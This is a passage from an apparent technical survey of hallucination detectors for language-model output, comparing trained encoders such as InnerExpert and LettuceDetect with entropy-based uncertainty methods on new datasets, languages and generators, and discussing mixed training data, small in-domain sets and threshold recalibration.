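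However, trained detectors sometimes work on new data. Fonseca and colleagues trained InnerExpert on current-affairs questions from 2024 and 2025, then tested it on questions from 2026 and on four other question-answering datasets. The table gives token-level AUC for one version of InnerExpert and for entropy, for each of two generators.

| Test questions | InnerExpert, Gemma | Entropy, Gemma | InnerExpert, OLMoE | Entropy, OLMoE |
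|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs, 2026 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| FreshQA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Entropy's performance varies less between datasets, but InnerExpert performs better on all of them. InnerExpert's task was easier than moving from RAGTruth to PsiloQA because only the questions changed, while the generator stayed the same and one language model labelled all the data. The choice of classifier also mattered. On OLMoE's answers to SQuAD, two of the five versions that Fonseca's group trained had an AUC below 0.5, while entropy had 0.65.

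A new generator affects uncertainty methods too, and an entropy threshold that suits OLMoE may not suit Gemma.

Apart from the PsiloQA comparison, few studies have tested encoders and uncertainty methods on the same unfamiliar data. On HalluEntity, the uncertainty method Focus had an AP of 0.40 in tests by Yeh's group. In tests by Rykov's group, the encoder mmBERT had an AP of 0.41 after training on RAGTruth, 0.56 after PsiloQA and 0.63 after both. The comparison is rough because Yeh's group scored short units of text and Rykov's group scored characters. Still, an encoder with suitable training seems to keep its lead over uncertainty methods on biographies by a new generator, though one trained only on RAGTruth may have no lead.

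### Training on more varied data

The most direct remedy is to add examples of the new kind of text to the training set. Min's group added programming solutions and mathematics solutions by Gemini, then repeated its tests. The table gives the new F1 scores, with the changes in brackets.

| Solutions written by | Mathematics | Code-Elo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 (0.0) | 73.6 (+24.2) | 70.2 (+28.9) |
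| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.5 (+1.1) | 68.2 (+45.9) | 56.8 (+29.2) |

Adding code closed the gap between tasks without harming performance on mathematics, but caused somewhat more false alarms on correct programs. Adding Gemini's mathematics solutions barely helped, which supports the idea that Gemini's mistakes are harder to find and not just unfamiliar.

Min's group also trained separate detectors and merged their weights by averaging or other methods, which avoids retraining on all the data. The merged detectors did nearly as well on code, but their F1 on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics solutions fell to between 41% and 50%.

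Encoders also benefit from mixed training data. LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, which was trained this way, scores 0.51 span-F1 on the programming answers, compared with 0.17 for LettuceDetect-large. The test answers come from 12 software projects that don't appear in the training data, so the detector can't have memorised their code. On RAGTruth, its span-F1 is about six points lower than LettuceDetect-large's, but it is built on a smaller encoder, so the mixed data may not be the cause.

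More training data doesn't always help if it differs from the text being checked. Verdha added RAGBench to RAGTruth and retrained both sizes of LettuceDetect on the combined data. On RAGTruth, the larger model's response-level F1 fell from 79.2% to 77.2%, and the smaller model's stayed at 76%. On RAGBench, adding RAGTruth raised the smaller model's F1 from 40.7% to 45.0% and left the larger model's at 43%. RAGBench labels whole sentences and RAGTruth labels exact spans, so the combined data was labeled inconsistently.

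### Adding a small set from the new domain

A few hundred examples can recover much of the performance lost when the language changes. Herrlein's group added hand-corrected German examples to the English training data and measured the effect on German passages. The last row uses only machine-translated German examples. All figures are percentages.

| German training examples | Accuracy | AUC | Hallucinations found | Correct spans accepted |
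|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 84.9 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 80.9 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 65.1 | 73.9 | 79.5 | 51.5 |
| 876 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| 6,344, machine-translated | 66.4 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 72.4 |

With 876 German examples, the detector regained about two-thirds of the accuracy it had lost. The machine translations were more plentiful, but they helped slightly less when the detector saw the whole passage and slightly more when it saw only the preceding text. Herrlein's group had to discard more than a quarter of the translations because translation had introduced errors in the marked words.

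HaDeS may be a favourable case because it marks the span to judge. Finding exact boundaries in a new kind of text probably takes more examples. The encoder that did well on ToolHACE was trained on 37,135 examples, and Ivanov's group didn't test smaller training sets.

### Resetting the threshold

Most of the German gain seems to come from a shift in the detector's scores rather than better recognition of errors. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose by less than two points, while accuracy rose by five. Without German examples, the detector gave many correct spans a score above 0.5. Its ranking was fairly good, but its Brier score (the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true labels, where lower is better) was 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every span a probability of 0.5.

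The same thing may have happened on HalluEntity. Training on both datasets gave mmBERT its best AP but its worst IoU, which suggests that it ranked the text well but marked the wrong amount of it as hallucinated. Training on the mixed data shifted Verdha's larger detector in the other direction, raising its precision on RAGTruth from 80% to 86% and lowering its recall from 78% to 70%. Only about 12% of RAGBench's examples contain a hallucination, so the detector probably learned to predict fewer.

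If only the frequency of hallucinations changes, a developer can calculate the correction. Suppose that a share $q$ of tokens were hallucinated in training and a share $q'$ are hallucinated in the new text. A well-calibrated output $p$ then corresponds to a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{q'}{q}}{p\,\dfrac{q'}{q} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-q'}{1-q}}.$$

With $q$ = 0.30 and $q'$ = 0.05, a token with an output of 0.50 has only an 11% chance of being hallucinated. The threshold has to rise from 0.50 to about 0.89 to flag only tokens that are more likely hallucinated than not. The formula doesn't apply if the hallucinations also look different, as they do in code. A developer would then have to try several thresholds on labelled examples of the new text, which takes far less computation than retraining.

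None of these experiments changed only the threshold, so it's uncertain how much a new threshold would help. Changing the threshold also can't fix a poor ranking, such as LettuceDetect-base's on English PsiloQA.
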